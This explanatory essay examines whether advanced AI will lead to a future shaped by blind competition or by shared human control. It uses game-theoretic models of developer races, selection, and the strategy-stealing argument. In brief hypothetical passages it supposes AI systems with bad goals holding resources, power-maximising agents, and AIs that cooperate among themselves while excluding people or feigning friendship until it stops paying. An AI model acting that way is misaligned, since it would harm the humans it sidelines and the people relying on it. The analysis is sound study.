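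Finnveden and colleagues claim only that making arrangements last would be feasible, and people may decide not to do it. If they do try, they could have the means soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. It argues that many ways of making arrangements last could then arrive in quick succession.

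Hanson doubts that any form of control would last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to the philosopher William MacAskill, he argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet competing aliens in about a billion years. This prediction is speculative, and control for a billion years would still settle almost everything people today might care about.

If someone eventually gains lasting control, the period when nobody is in control is temporary. It may still be long, and what happens during it may limit what anyone can choose afterwards.

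### Choosing late

Whoever eventually takes control may already have been changed by competition. If the digital workers who love working without rest formed a world government and used AI to lock in their values, they would control the future from then on, but that future would still be evolutionary in Assadi's sense.

Locking in choices early might give today's people control over the distant future by taking it away from those who will live in it. *The Choice Transition* quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who warned that if one generation gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be "the patients of that power".

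Competition could also end in a lasting arrangement that nobody chose. Forethought expects that the first division of star systems would strongly influence who held them later, even if the owners traded some. If settlers raced for the stars, the first division would mostly reflect who was fastest.

A reader of Forethought's article asks what would happen if several lasting AI institutions had conflicting values. They might end up like the three trading organisations that divide the planet in the faster version of Critch's story. Each controls its own territory, but they cannot stop an arms race that none of them wants. The lack of control would then last, because AI had made each competitor permanent without giving them a way to agree.

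## Tests for telling nobody's control from shared control

An arms race that every participant would like to stop looks like a clear case of control by nobody. But each participant decides to arm, and together they could disarm, so it also looks like shared control that the participants use badly. Arguments about such cases rely on five tests, usually without naming them:

- Wants: would the outcome change if one participant, or all of them, wanted something else?
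- Bargain: would those who were dominant beforehand have accepted the outcome as a compromise?
- Purpose: did someone set up the competition for a purpose?
- Joint action: could the participants change the outcome by acting together?
- Explanation: do people's choices explain the outcome better than forces nobody chose?

The wants test comes from the definition of control, the bargain and purpose tests from Assadi, and the explanation test from *The Choice Transition*. The claim that a group can hold a power it has never used depends on the joint-action test. An invented game shows where the tests give different results.

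### Ten developers

Ten developers of AI are each either careful or fast. Going fast earns a developer 3, perhaps through earlier sales. It also costs all ten developers 1 each, including the fast one, perhaps because accidents make customers distrust the whole industry. If *n* developers go fast, the payoffs are:

- fast developer: 3 − *n*
- careful developer: −*n*

A developer that switches from careful to fast earns 3 and bears 1 of the extra cost, so it gains 2 whatever the others do. All ten therefore go fast, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. If all had stayed careful, each would have had 0. If only one stays careful, it gets −9 and the others get −6 each. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

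### If the developers wanted something else

Suppose one developer comes to value caution for its own sake and slows down. If all ten stay in business, nine are fast instead of ten and the damage to each developer falls by a tenth, so the developer that slowed down has only a little influence.

In a real race, one refusal might have more effect, because rivals react. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a game where unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but raised that player's risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had chosen it, and when they had fallen behind. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not significantly predict their choices. These results come from exploratory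 analysis, after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. If they hold up, a careful developer could make its rivals more careful too, at least when there are few enough developers to watch one another.

Some changes in what all ten developers want would alter the outcome, and others would not. They already prefer a careful industry to a fast one, and even if they minded the damage twice as much, each would still gain 1 by going fast. But they would behave differently if they cared enough about one another. If each developer counts a loss to any other as a fraction *w* of the same loss to itself, going fast is worth 2 − 9*w* to it. This is negative once *w* is above 2/9, so ten developers that cared about each rival a quarter as much as about themselves would all be careful.

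The outcome therefore depends on what the developers want but doesn't match it. Since control requires both, ten self-interested developers each influence the damage but don't control it, even together.

### What they would have accepted

The bargain test compares the outcome with what people wanted. Assadi counts a future as chosen if it lies within the "bargaining range" of the actors who were dominant before it began, which is the set of outcomes they could all have accepted instead of continued conflict. Without this exception, any treaty that left both sides dissatisfied would count as a future nobody chose.

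The idea appears in the political scientist James Fearon's work on why wars happen, which Assadi draws on. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100 to each, and both think the first country has a 60% chance of winning a war. If fighting would cost each side 10, the first country expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the second expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both gain from any settlement that gives the first country between 50 and 70. A settlement that gives it 52 would count as chosen, even though each country would have preferred to get all the land.

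If the ten developers stay in conflict, each gets −7. An agreement that let six go fast would give those six −3 and the other four −6, so all ten would be better off. Agreements that let fewer go fast would also leave all ten better off. Nobody would sign an agreement for all ten to go fast, because that is what they get without one. So the bargain test gives the same result as the wants test, that the developers didn't choose this outcome.

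The test gives stranger results in other cases. If a chip shortage stopped six developers from going fast, the four fast ones would get −1 and the other six −4. That result is within the range, so it would count as chosen, even though nobody agreed to it and the shortage would have happened whatever anyone wanted.

A worse conflict also widens the range of outcomes that count as chosen. Suppose that if all ten developers went fast, a disaster would lower each one's payoff by another 10. A developer would then rather be the only careful one, with a payoff of −9, than join the others and get −17. Almost any outcome short of the disaster would count as chosen, because the alternative was so bad.

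It also matters who was dominant. Assadi refers both to a direction that "almost no one" would have chosen and to what the dominant actors would have chosen. These differ when a powerful few profit from something that harms everyone else. If fast development harmed a million bystanders instead of the industry, the ten developers might happily accept it, but almost nobody else would.

### Who set up the competition

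Businesses can compete for customers and politicians for votes in a future that Assadi would count as chosen. The test is whether some actor set up the competition for a purpose or it emerged from uncoordinated actions.

Suppose a ministry licensed ten developers instead of one because it wanted cheap software. The competition then has a purpose, but the ministry did not intend any accidents that result. It has control over them only if it can still change the rules or withdraw licences. If the ministry closed years ago, the competition continues with nobody in control of it.

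Competition can also acquire a purpose after it begins. The philosopher Nozick points out in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994) that markets in the West mostly grew bit by bit, as people tried to extend one market or another. Later, some governments set out to create whole market societies. An invisible-hand explanation describes how a pattern arises among people who didn't have it in mind. Nozick asks whether such an explanation still applies when somebody created a market to get the pattern it produces, or when people now keep an older market partly because they like the results.

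He leaves both questions open, but the wants test suggests an answer about control. If the people who maintain a market would change its rules when they disliked the results, they have some control over those results, whoever started the market. If they couldn't change the rules, the market's original purpose makes no difference. *The Choice Transition* lists laws, political institutions and corporations among the forces that people chose but can't easily change.

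Nozick also describes how a ruling class might form by accident. Rich families send their children to the same schools, the children marry one another, and companies recruit from the same circles. Once the class exists, its members might preserve it on purpose. Looking only at how the class formed would miss that later control.

### What they could do together

Each of the ten developers would get 0 if all were careful, but a smaller group could also improve its position. If four agree to be careful and the other six stay fast, the four get −6 each instead of −7. In a pact of three, each member would still get −7.

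The six outsiders do even better, with −3 each, and any member of the pact could gain 2 by breaking it, so the four need a way to enforce it. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries joining an environmental treaty should hand over a large deposit as security. In the game, a deposit of more than 2 would be enough, because a developer that broke the pact would lose more than it gained. A bank that all four trusted to hold the deposits would give them the power to enforce the pact, which they otherwise lack.

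The joint-action test must therefore count only what the participants have some means of doing together. Otherwise, every war and traffic jam would qualify as shared control.

### What best explains the outcome

*The Choice Transition* asks which forces would feature most in an explanation of a period of history, in order to find out which ones shape it. Its present-day example is factory farming, which results from markets supplying meat to the millions of people who like it, even though many people find the farms repugnant. The essay also lists deliberate attempts to shape the world, including the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations. It says that the number and competence of a project's supporters and opponents don't seem enough to explain whether it succeeded.

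The ten developers' decisions and their payoffs both explain why they went fast. Each developer chose to, but anyone who knew the payoffs could have predicted the result, and ten other self-interested developers would have done the same. The payoffs explain more about why the whole industry is fast, but the best explanation for why one developer cut its safety tests in March may be a decision its directors made.

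A single pattern can need several explanations. In 1978, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit divided invisible-hand explanations into "aggregate" and "functional-evolutionary" ones. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987) argues that no one form of explanation can explain everything she assigned to the aggregate kind, and it separates out "genetic" explanations, which cover how a pattern arose. For example, an industry might have become fast because one company took a gamble, but stayed fast because of the payoffs.

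Nor does an explanation in terms of choices establish control. The ten developers' choices explain an outcome that all ten dislike.

### When losers disappear

Now suppose that low-earning developers close and copies of high earners replace them. The developer that refuses to go fast gets −9 while the other nine get −6, so a copy of a fast developer soon replaces it. All ten are then fast again, and the refusal has made no lasting difference.

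If all ten became careful, the change would last longer, because each would earn 0 and none would fall behind. But if one copy happened to be fast, it would earn 2 while the others earned −1, and fast copies would spread. The pact of four would fail too, even if the deposits kept its members from cheating, because they would earn 3 less than the outsiders.

A fine for going fast also works differently under selection. A self-interested developer choosing between the two options gains 2 by going fast, so any fine above 2 deters it. Under selection, what counts is how a developer does compared with its rivals. Everyone bears the damage equally, so a fast developer is always 3 ahead of a careful one, and the fine has to exceed 3. A fine of 2.5 gives these payoffs:

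| Number of fast developers | Each fast developer | Each careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 | −8.5 | −9 |
| 10 | −9.5 | none |

A developer that switches from careful to fast loses 0.5, whether the others are careful (from 0 to −0.5) or fast (from −9 to −9.5). Developers that choose therefore become careful and end with 0. But whenever both kinds are present, the fast developers score 0.5 more than the careful ones, so selection makes all ten fast. They end with −9.5. This is worse than having no fine, unless someone gives the money back.

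*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) shows that the same thing can happen to firms. A firm with market power can give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals even more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful" in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*.

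*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives an extreme example with two players and two actions, A and B. If both play A, they get 4 each. If both play B, they get 0. If they differ, the A player gets 1 and the B player gets 2. Each player gets more from A than from B whatever the other does, so two players choosing what gives them the most would both play A. But a B player always gets more than an A opponent, so only B is stable under selection, and both players end up with 0.

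The gap between the two fines depends on who suffers the damage. Suppose a larger population of *N* developers keeps forming random groups of ten, and the damage stays within each group. Most of a fast developer's competitors are then in other groups and escape its damage. Selection favours careful developers once the fine exceeds:

2 + 9 / (*N* − 1)

The fine must exceed 3 with 10 developers, about 2.47 with 20, and about 2.09 with 100. A fine of 2.5 would work with 20 developers but not with 10. If each fast developer cost every competitor 1, however many there were, the gap would stay at 1. If the damage fell only on outsiders, choosers would also need a fine above 3, so there would be no gap.

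*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of population size with five AI models. Groups of six agents paid into a shared pool and risked losing their savings if it missed a target. Within a group, an agent that paid less earned more on average than one that paid more, unless the group missed the target and was certain to lose everything. In a population of six, selection favoured the model that paid least, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of thirty that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that paid exactly its fair share, if the risk of loss was moderate or high. Huynh and colleagues calculated these effects from payoffs in games the models had played, and did not replace any agents.

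### A market, copied agents and a race

We can apply the tests to more realistic cases. One is a market for a standard product, where competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more unit. Another is a race in which a few long-lived developers skip safety tests that all of them would like to keep.

The third is a population of copied AI agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes twenty agents that were given arithmetic problems to solve. They ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. When one went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced its own. In one market, agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced, but not for mistakes. Over 25 rounds their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because instructions that led to shorter answers also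 led to worse ones. The agents couldn't have planned this, because they had no memory and nobody told them how the market worked.

The researchers had control, since accuracy rose to 94% when they fined agents for mistakes and made tokens free. The table therefore describes a hypothetical token market without them, in which thousands of customers each keep whichever agent is cheapest to run and find out too late that the answers are wrong.

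| Test | Market with low prices | Copied agents with wrong answers | Race without safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | One buyer or seller changes little; all buyers could change a lot | One agent changes nothing lasting; all agents would, until a cheaper variant appeared | One developer changes something; all would, if they cared enough about one another |
| Bargain | Acceptable if buyers were dominant; not if only sellers were | Not acceptable to the customers | Not acceptable, since all prefer to keep the tests |
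| Purpose | Often, because legislators protect competition to keep prices low | No, though each customer chose an agent for a purpose | No |
| Joint action | Yes, through laws or a sellers' cartel | No for the agents; yes for customers who can agree on a standard | Yes, if the developers can enforce a pact |
| Explanation | Market forces, within laws people chose | Selection | Choices under pressure from rivals |
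| Best description | Shared control | Nobody's control | Nobody's control, though a pact could change that |

In the market, the purpose test points to people's choices, while the explanation test points partly to forces nobody chose. Both answers can be right because legislators can choose the rules without choosing any particular price. Nozick similarly says that the existence of a market society created on purpose has no invisible-hand explanation, but particular results within its markets do. The bargain test gives two answers because buyers and sellers want different prices. A cartel would suit the sellers, but no higher price would suit everyone.

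For copied agents, the answers depend on who counts as a participant. The agents can't change the outcome, but the customers could by agreeing to buy only agents that passed an accuracy test. Until the customers have a way to do that, they don't share control over accuracy, even though they share an interest in it.

In the race, the bargain test suggests that nobody chose the outcome, while the joint-action test suggests that the developers could still choose another. This combination makes the race a trap. If the developers had all accepted the outcome, they would have nothing to escape, and if no joint action could change it, they would be like people caught in a storm. The explanation test favours shared control only because it counts decisions people make under pressure, whether or not they want the overall result.

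When the tests disagree, the wants test should take priority, because it is the only one that follows from what control means. The bargain test helps show whether the outcome matches people's wants, and the joint-action test helps show whether a change in those wants could have any effect. A competition's purpose is useful evidence if someone is still pursuing it. The explanation test is the least reliable, because its result depends on the question being asked.

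### Whether replacement makes the difference

The ten-developer game suggests that participants share control while the losers stay, and that nobody has control once copies of the winners replace the losers. This rule is an inference from the game, and neither Assadi nor Nozick proposes it. Nozick comes closest when he separates filtering processes, which eliminate whatever doesn't fit a pattern, from equilibrium processes, in which each part adjusts to its surroundings. But he treats both as invisible-hand processes and doesn't claim that people have more control in one than in the other. He also notes that the two can combine, because some people's adjustments can filter out others. For example, customers who change where they shop can put a baker out of business.

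Replacement does take away influence, as the rule states. While the ten developers remain, one refusal reduces the damage, a pact of four can help its members, and a fine of 2.5 makes everyone careful, but replacement undoes all three effects.

But the ten lasting developers weren't sharing control, since they all ended with −7 and all wanted 0. Assadi likewise says an evolutionary future can come about through large externalities (harms that people impose on others), as well as through changes in what actors want or which kinds of actor dominate. So nobody can be in control even without replacement.

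Replacing losers is also not sufficient to leave nobody in control, because it removes control only when selection is blind. Voters get their share of control through elections, which replace losing politicians with winning ones. A customer who tests twenty AI agents and copies the most accurate one is also replacing losers. In both cases, somebody who cares about the result decides who loses.

Selection can also change behaviour without replacing anyone. If every firm in an industry copies the output of the most profitable one, theory predicts that the price will fall until it equals the cost of producing one more unit, the same outcome as if selection had replaced firms. A firm that produces more lowers the price for everyone, but it sells more at that price than its rivals, so they copy it. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) finds that this result no longer holds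 in theory if the firms' fixed costs differ even slightly, but the prediction still worked well in its experiments.

Copying and replacement can therefore be much the same for predicting behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses one term, the intensity of selection, both for how quickly agents learn from successful peers and for how quickly users or developers replace them. It describes this intensity as crucial for finding incentives that encourage cooperation. For example, if the ten developers stayed in business but copied whoever earned most, a fine of 2.5 would fail, just as it does when copies replace them.

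But a developer that copied its fast rivals, like the foragers who took up farming, may still prefer the old way. If so, it would support a larger fine. Replacement therefore has its greatest effect on whether the participants can regain control, especially if the copies also inherit a preference for speed.

Many uses of AI will probably fall between nobody's control and shared control. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 people who run AI assistants with little supervision. People who do badly tend to copy the model a more successful person chose and the general attitude that person told it to take. The less successful assistants disappear but their users remain, so someone who gave up a considerate assistant because a ruthless one earned more can still miss the old one and vote for a rule that would make it worth using again.

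## Whether competition eliminates values that carry a cost

Someone who misses a considerate assistant can vote to bring it back, but the vote will succeed only while enough people still care about such things. Long competition could eliminate those people. If people or AI agents that hold a certain value grow slightly more slowly than those that don't, almost none of the holders may be left after enough generations, and what they wanted will then no longer affect anything. Whether this happens depends on how much the value slows their growth and whether they can find a way to keep it without growing more slowly.

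### How a small cost adds up

Imagine a large population of AI agents that earn money and use it to pay for more copies of themselves. Some of them also spend a little on music, which doesn't help them earn, so their growth rate is lower by *s* per generation. If *p* is the share of agents that love music, the odds that a random agent loves it are *p* to 1 − *p*. After *t* generations:

odds = starting odds × e^(−*st*)

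Suppose *s* is 0.01 and 99% of the agents love music at the start. By the time only 1% do, the odds have fallen from 99:1 to 1:99, a factor of 9,801. This takes about 919 generations, which is about 919 years if a generation lasts a year and about 18 years if it lasts a week.

The formula comes from the replicator equation, a standard tool in evolutionary game theory. *Should we expect the future to be good?* applies the equation to groups of people with different values. Starting with a larger share of music lovers only delays their decline. If 99.9% of the agents loved music at first instead of 99%, their share would take 231 generations longer to fall to 1%.

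Agents may also adopt the value deliberately. Suppose a fraction *m* of those without it do so in each generation. Conversion then adds music lovers while selection removes them, and their share settles at *m*/*s*. If *m* is 0.002 and *s* is 0.01, 20% of the agents will go on loving music indefinitely, even though it remains a disadvantage. If *m* is larger than *s*, all the agents will end up loving music.

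Human history has few clear examples of competition eliminating values that put their holders at a disadvantage. Brian Tomasik writes in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) that evolutionary pressure on people's values is fairly weak today, apart from cases such as the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children. The Shakers had to rely on converts and adopted children, and they have almost died out.

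A value can also spread for a while before it declines. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson imagines people whose actions make the colour purple more common. If purple doesn't help them reproduce, and their other habits leave them with fewer descendants than their rivals, purple will eventually decline along with them. Hanson accepts that they may not care about having more descendants than their rivals, but then people like them will have less and less influence on what happens.

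The model relies on some strong assumptions. It assumes that a value puts its holders at the same competitive disadvantage however common the value is, and that they face this disadvantage in every generation. It also assumes that copies inherit the value exactly, that all the agents compete in one population, and that the competition lasts long enough for selection to eliminate the value. People who expect good values to survive mostly argue that the holders can postpone the disadvantage, or that the values help them compete.

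### Races nobody wants, and rivals who want them

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. By goodness he meant things like pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He thinks human workers will not be able to compete with advanced AI, but that human values still might. Parents who love their children can hire a security guard to protect them. In the same way, people could have AI systems do all the work and still direct it according to human values.

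Carlsmith sets aside the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue those values. Even if engineers solved it, the values might still be a handicap. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch conflates two ways competition could then destroy what people care about.

Negative-sum competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Carlsmith's example is Hanson's idea of a race to colonise space, in which the settlers burn huge amounts of matter and energy to travel slightly faster. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies. If both go slowly, each gets 50. If both race, each still gets 50 but burns 40% of them, leaving the equivalent of 30. If only one races, it gets 90 and burns 40%, leaving 54, while the slow group gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each group does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither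 did.

An enforceable agreement would solve this, because nobody wants the waste. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements and hopes that better technology will make promises more credible.

The other danger is a rival that does want the waste. Carlsmith describes beings with power-maximising values, which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no other use for them. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an AI system that only wanted paperclips would sign a treaty against this, because it would need the galaxy's metal. Power-maximisers would have no reason to sign, because the treaty would ban the very thing they want to do.

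Carlsmith concludes that coordination can't solve this problem. It can't eliminate the waste, but the two groups might still be able to strike a bargain. The other group could offer the power-maximisers 60 of the 100 galaxies to burn as they liked, in return for keeping the remaining 40, which it would no longer have to burn. If they could enforce the deal, both groups would do better than in a race, but 60 galaxies would still be lost.

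Negative-sum competition can also turn into the harder problem by eliminating the people who want to end it. If settlers who regret the race multiply 1% more slowly per generation than those who enjoy it, almost nobody will want an agreement by the thousandth generation.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Good values have no inherent disadvantage if the agents that hold them can do whatever their rivals do. This is the strategy-stealing assumption, named after a mathematical argument about games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Both players can't always win, so the second player has no such strategy.

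Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the idea to AI. Suppose AI systems with bad goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people form 99 groups, each as capable as the AI systems, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, and people would keep 99% of the total. Christiano means flexible influence, such as money, which its holder can later use for almost anything. He offers the claim that people would keep their share as a working assumption rather than an established fact.

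Christiano made a related argument earlier, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), where he denied that natural selection favours selfishness as such. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as an egoist who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist started making people happy at once while the egoist expanded, the egoist would end up with everything, so the altruist should expand first too.

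Christiano gives two reasons why history has looked different. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that simply want food and mates spread. People also can't copy their values into their children. A charitable foundation has the same difficulty because it has to hire new staff, and over the years its values drift back towards those of the general public. AI systems that planned far ahead and copied themselves accurately would have neither limitation.

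Selection would then favour patient agents, whatever their goals. A bakery that reinvests all its profits outgrows one that spends half of them, whether its owner wants to leave money to her grandchildren or buy a yacht.

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, worked out how much a civilisation competing for space would be held back if it waited until it had finished expanding to act on its values. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start sending out self-copying probes at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the other only wants to spread. The first civilisation's probes have to carry an extra instruction, either to create good lives after the expansion or to obey orders that arrive later.

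Any such probe needs an enormous store of software, maps and technical knowledge. Shulman guesses that the extra instruction might add a billionth to this store. Because engines, fuel and machinery weigh far more than data, the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. After the rival had travelled 10 billion light years, the happy civilisation would be 0.01 light years behind, or about four days' travel at the speed of light. Random events such as meteorite collisions would affect the outcome more than this delay.

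The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the probes would run out of reachable space before a difference of a trillionth mattered. Without that limit, even a trillionth would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. In the model, likewise, the fall from 99% to 1% would take about 9 trillion generations if *s* were a trillionth per generation instead of 0.01.

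Shulman accepts that the happy civilisation would join in some of the burning at first, wherever it noticeably increased speed. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, it would gain less and less from this and could stop, so the last galaxies it settled would remain almost whole.

Hanson replied that this could work, but only for settlers with a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it. Another reader worried that settlers might have to use everything they captured to defend it, and that the probes might themselves suffer. Shulman thought a probe would have little room for the computing a mind needs, and the reader ended up somewhat less pessimistic.

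### Costs that agents can't postpone

An agent that plans to enjoy its values later has to make sure that its successors will still hold them. Suppose it spends 1% of its resources checking each new generation of copies, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want as long as they are powerful. The checking may slow the agent's growth by about as much as enjoying its values now would have. The problem gets worse if growing quickly means adopting new kinds of mind that nobody fully understands, since those are the hardest to check.

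A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* similarly suggested that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among rivals built in other ways. Christiano replied that a rival unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. That is a large exception, because an agent that dies early can't benefit from its patience.

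Carlsmith lists other ways in which the assumption might fail:

- An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both.
- The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which good agents would count as a loss.
- Agents that protect human bodies have a weak point that their rivals lack.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
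- Agents that don't stop to think may move faster, even if they would regret their choices on reflection.

*Should we expect the future to be good?* argues that caution puts people who care strongly about the far future at a disadvantage. They hesitate because they know that a bold action could go badly wrong and that their own moral views may be mistaken. A politician who thinks only about the next election can change the distant future without hesitating.

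The same paper objects that patient people can also be fanatics. In one of its examples, 1% of a population cares about the long term and has good values, 0.2% are fanatics, and the rest think only of the short term. Their growth rates are 1.5, 1.8 and 1 respectively. The good group rises to just over 20% of the population, by which time about half of the population are fanatics, then falls back to about 1% by the 20th time step. The paper claims only that nobody can be confident that fanatics won't grow faster. Fanatics have tended to recruit well in frightening times.

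A comment titled *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* separates two kinds of failure. The first occurs when influence is easier to gain in pursuit of some goals than others. For example, a company can check its profits every day but would find it much harder to check whether it had improved its customers' lives, so it is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue profit. The second occurs because the symmetry argument works only if one side's gain is always the other's loss. That isn't always true, because an agent can threaten to destroy something its rival values. Someone who cares about living people is easier to threaten in this way than someone who cares only about expansion.

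Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, thinks human error is a deeper problem. An AI system that respects its user's wishes also has to respect the user's mistakes, and a user who can't understand a rival's subtle strategy may not approve of copying it. Christiano answers that the user could give a broader instruction, such as to gain influence and leave the user in control of it. Dai points out that Christiano had earlier described these systems as following much narrower wishes, like scheduling an appointment. An assistant with narrow instructions is easier to trust but less able to compete, and Dai and Christiano don't settle how one system could be both trustworthy and competitive.

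Carlsmith admits that his case against the assumption involves a bit of cheating, because he can choose the rival that would do best against good values, and real competition may never produce that rival. But he also sees a steady pressure towards it, because agents that start to want power for its own sake may gain a small advantage. Even a world that begins with no power-maximisers could therefore drift towards them.

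### Competition that rewards cooperation

Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), argues that many good values help agents compete. In the arguments so far, good values are a disadvantage, which agents either accept or avoid for a while by setting the values aside. Millidge starts with the fact that there are a great many kinds of plankton. They drift in a fairly uniform ocean and compete for the same sunlight, so one might expect a single perfect kind to replace all the others.

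Millidge argues that improving any one ability brings diminishing benefits, and that an organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, so specialists do well. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

Frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's success depends on how common it is, helps maintain this variety. If one species becomes very common, the others gain by getting better at resisting or exploiting it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to politicians who band together against whoever is about to take over.

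The music lovers could survive in this way without any converts. Suppose their disadvantage is 0.02 × (*p* − 0.3) instead of a constant 0.01. They then lose ground when they make up more than 30% of the population and gain when they make up less, so their share settles at 30%. But there must be some reason why rarity helps them. Perhaps they notice patterns that other agents miss, a skill that is most useful when few have it. If music only wastes their time, it will waste just as much of it when they are rare. So the plankton are evidence that competition can preserve variety, but not that it will preserve any particular thing people value. Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values.

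Millidge argues that harsh competition produced the values people prize, whereas Alexander credits spare resources with letting people keep art and friendship. Millidge thinks spare resources mostly lead to random drift. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger and envy drove people to punish cheats. Later, societies taught ideas such as honour and justice, which let larger groups cooperate. Liberal societies let people with different beliefs work together, and they outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

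Bill and Rose's caps show how cooperation can benefit the person who cooperates. Suppose each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and Rose gives her cap every time until Bill keeps his, and then always keeps hers. If Bill always gives, he can expect 5 in total. If he always keeps, he gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4.5. A disposition to give therefore leaves Bill better off, and it would spread.

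More complicated simulations support this. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) describes an agent that forms beliefs about what other agents are trying to do. Agents that helped one another did well when they played repeatedly, and they could also do well in single encounters if others could watch and remember. In evolutionary contests, this agent beat earlier strategies and kept cooperation going under a wider range of conditions.

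Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. The talk gives six conditions for them and considers how AI agents might differ from people on each:

| Condition | What it does | How AI agents might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Lets a group restrain any one member | Some agents might be far more powerful than others |
| Gains from working together | Makes cooperation worthwhile | Agents with one narrow goal each may have little to trade |
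| Cheating that is possible but punishable | Gives agents a reason to develop honesty and a sense of justice | They might read one another's minds, so nobody could cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Makes cheats pay for it later | They would probably remember better than people do |
| Good communication | Makes large agreements possible | They might exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Makes simple rules such as "do not steal" useful | They might work out each time whether stealing pays |

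Some of these differences would increase cooperation but remove the values that support it among people. If nobody could lie, for example, agents would have no use for a sense of honour. Millidge also thinks AI systems might merge. To conquer a distant province, a pharaoh had to send a general, who might rebel, whereas an AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in touch with it. Groups of such minds could grow much larger than human empires. A group would have to offer potential members something they wanted, so its goals should reflect the values of those who joined.

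Millidge therefore recommends giving good values to as many AI systems as possible, so that they can unite against any that lack good values. The music model shows when this would work. Suppose the music lovers refuse to trade with the other agents, which lowers the others' growth rate by 0.05 × *p*, where *p* is the music lovers' share of all agents. Loving music still lowers their own growth rate by 0.01. If *p* starts above 20%, it will rise until every agent loves music, and if it starts below 20%, it will fall to zero. In the basic model, a larger starting share only delayed the music lovers' disappearance.

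### Cooperation without kindness

Several commenters on Millidge's talk accepted that AI systems might cooperate but doubted that this would benefit humans. One compared such systems to companies. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but nobody cares about a company for its own sake, and a world with only companies in it would be dead. Another pointed out that human cooperation developed among people of roughly similar power, and that people have treated other animals much worse.

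The condition of roughly equal power explains both worries. If institutions stop needing people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, machines could cooperate perfectly with one another and leave people out.

Another commenter distinguished caring about a friend from finding the friendship useful. Bill gains by giving his cap when there is a 60% chance of another round. If the chance drops to 40%, he gets about 3.3 from always giving and about 3.7 from always keeping. He will still give if he cares about Rose, but he will stop if he was giving only because he gained by it. The commenter argued that people drop merely useful habits all the time, such as using one kind of appointment calendar when a better one comes along, and that doing so takes no great intelligence. Capable AI systems could therefore behave like friends for centuries and stop as soon as it suited them.

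Evolution gave people real affection partly because their ancestors couldn't calculate the benefits of every friendship. AI systems that can calculate them may never need affection. They might still learn it from human writing before any competition between them begins, and it could last if it put them at little disadvantage. Millidge concedes much of this in reply to the comments, claiming only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, not that it always will. AI systems may cooperate without including people and without holding anything people would recognise as values.

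Tomasik makes a similar distinction. He expects powerful agents to keep returning favours because this helps them succeed, but he is much less sure that compassion will last for those who can't return a favour, such as animals. If Hanson is right that most people will eventually live near subsistence again, Tomasik thinks this compassion will probably fade.

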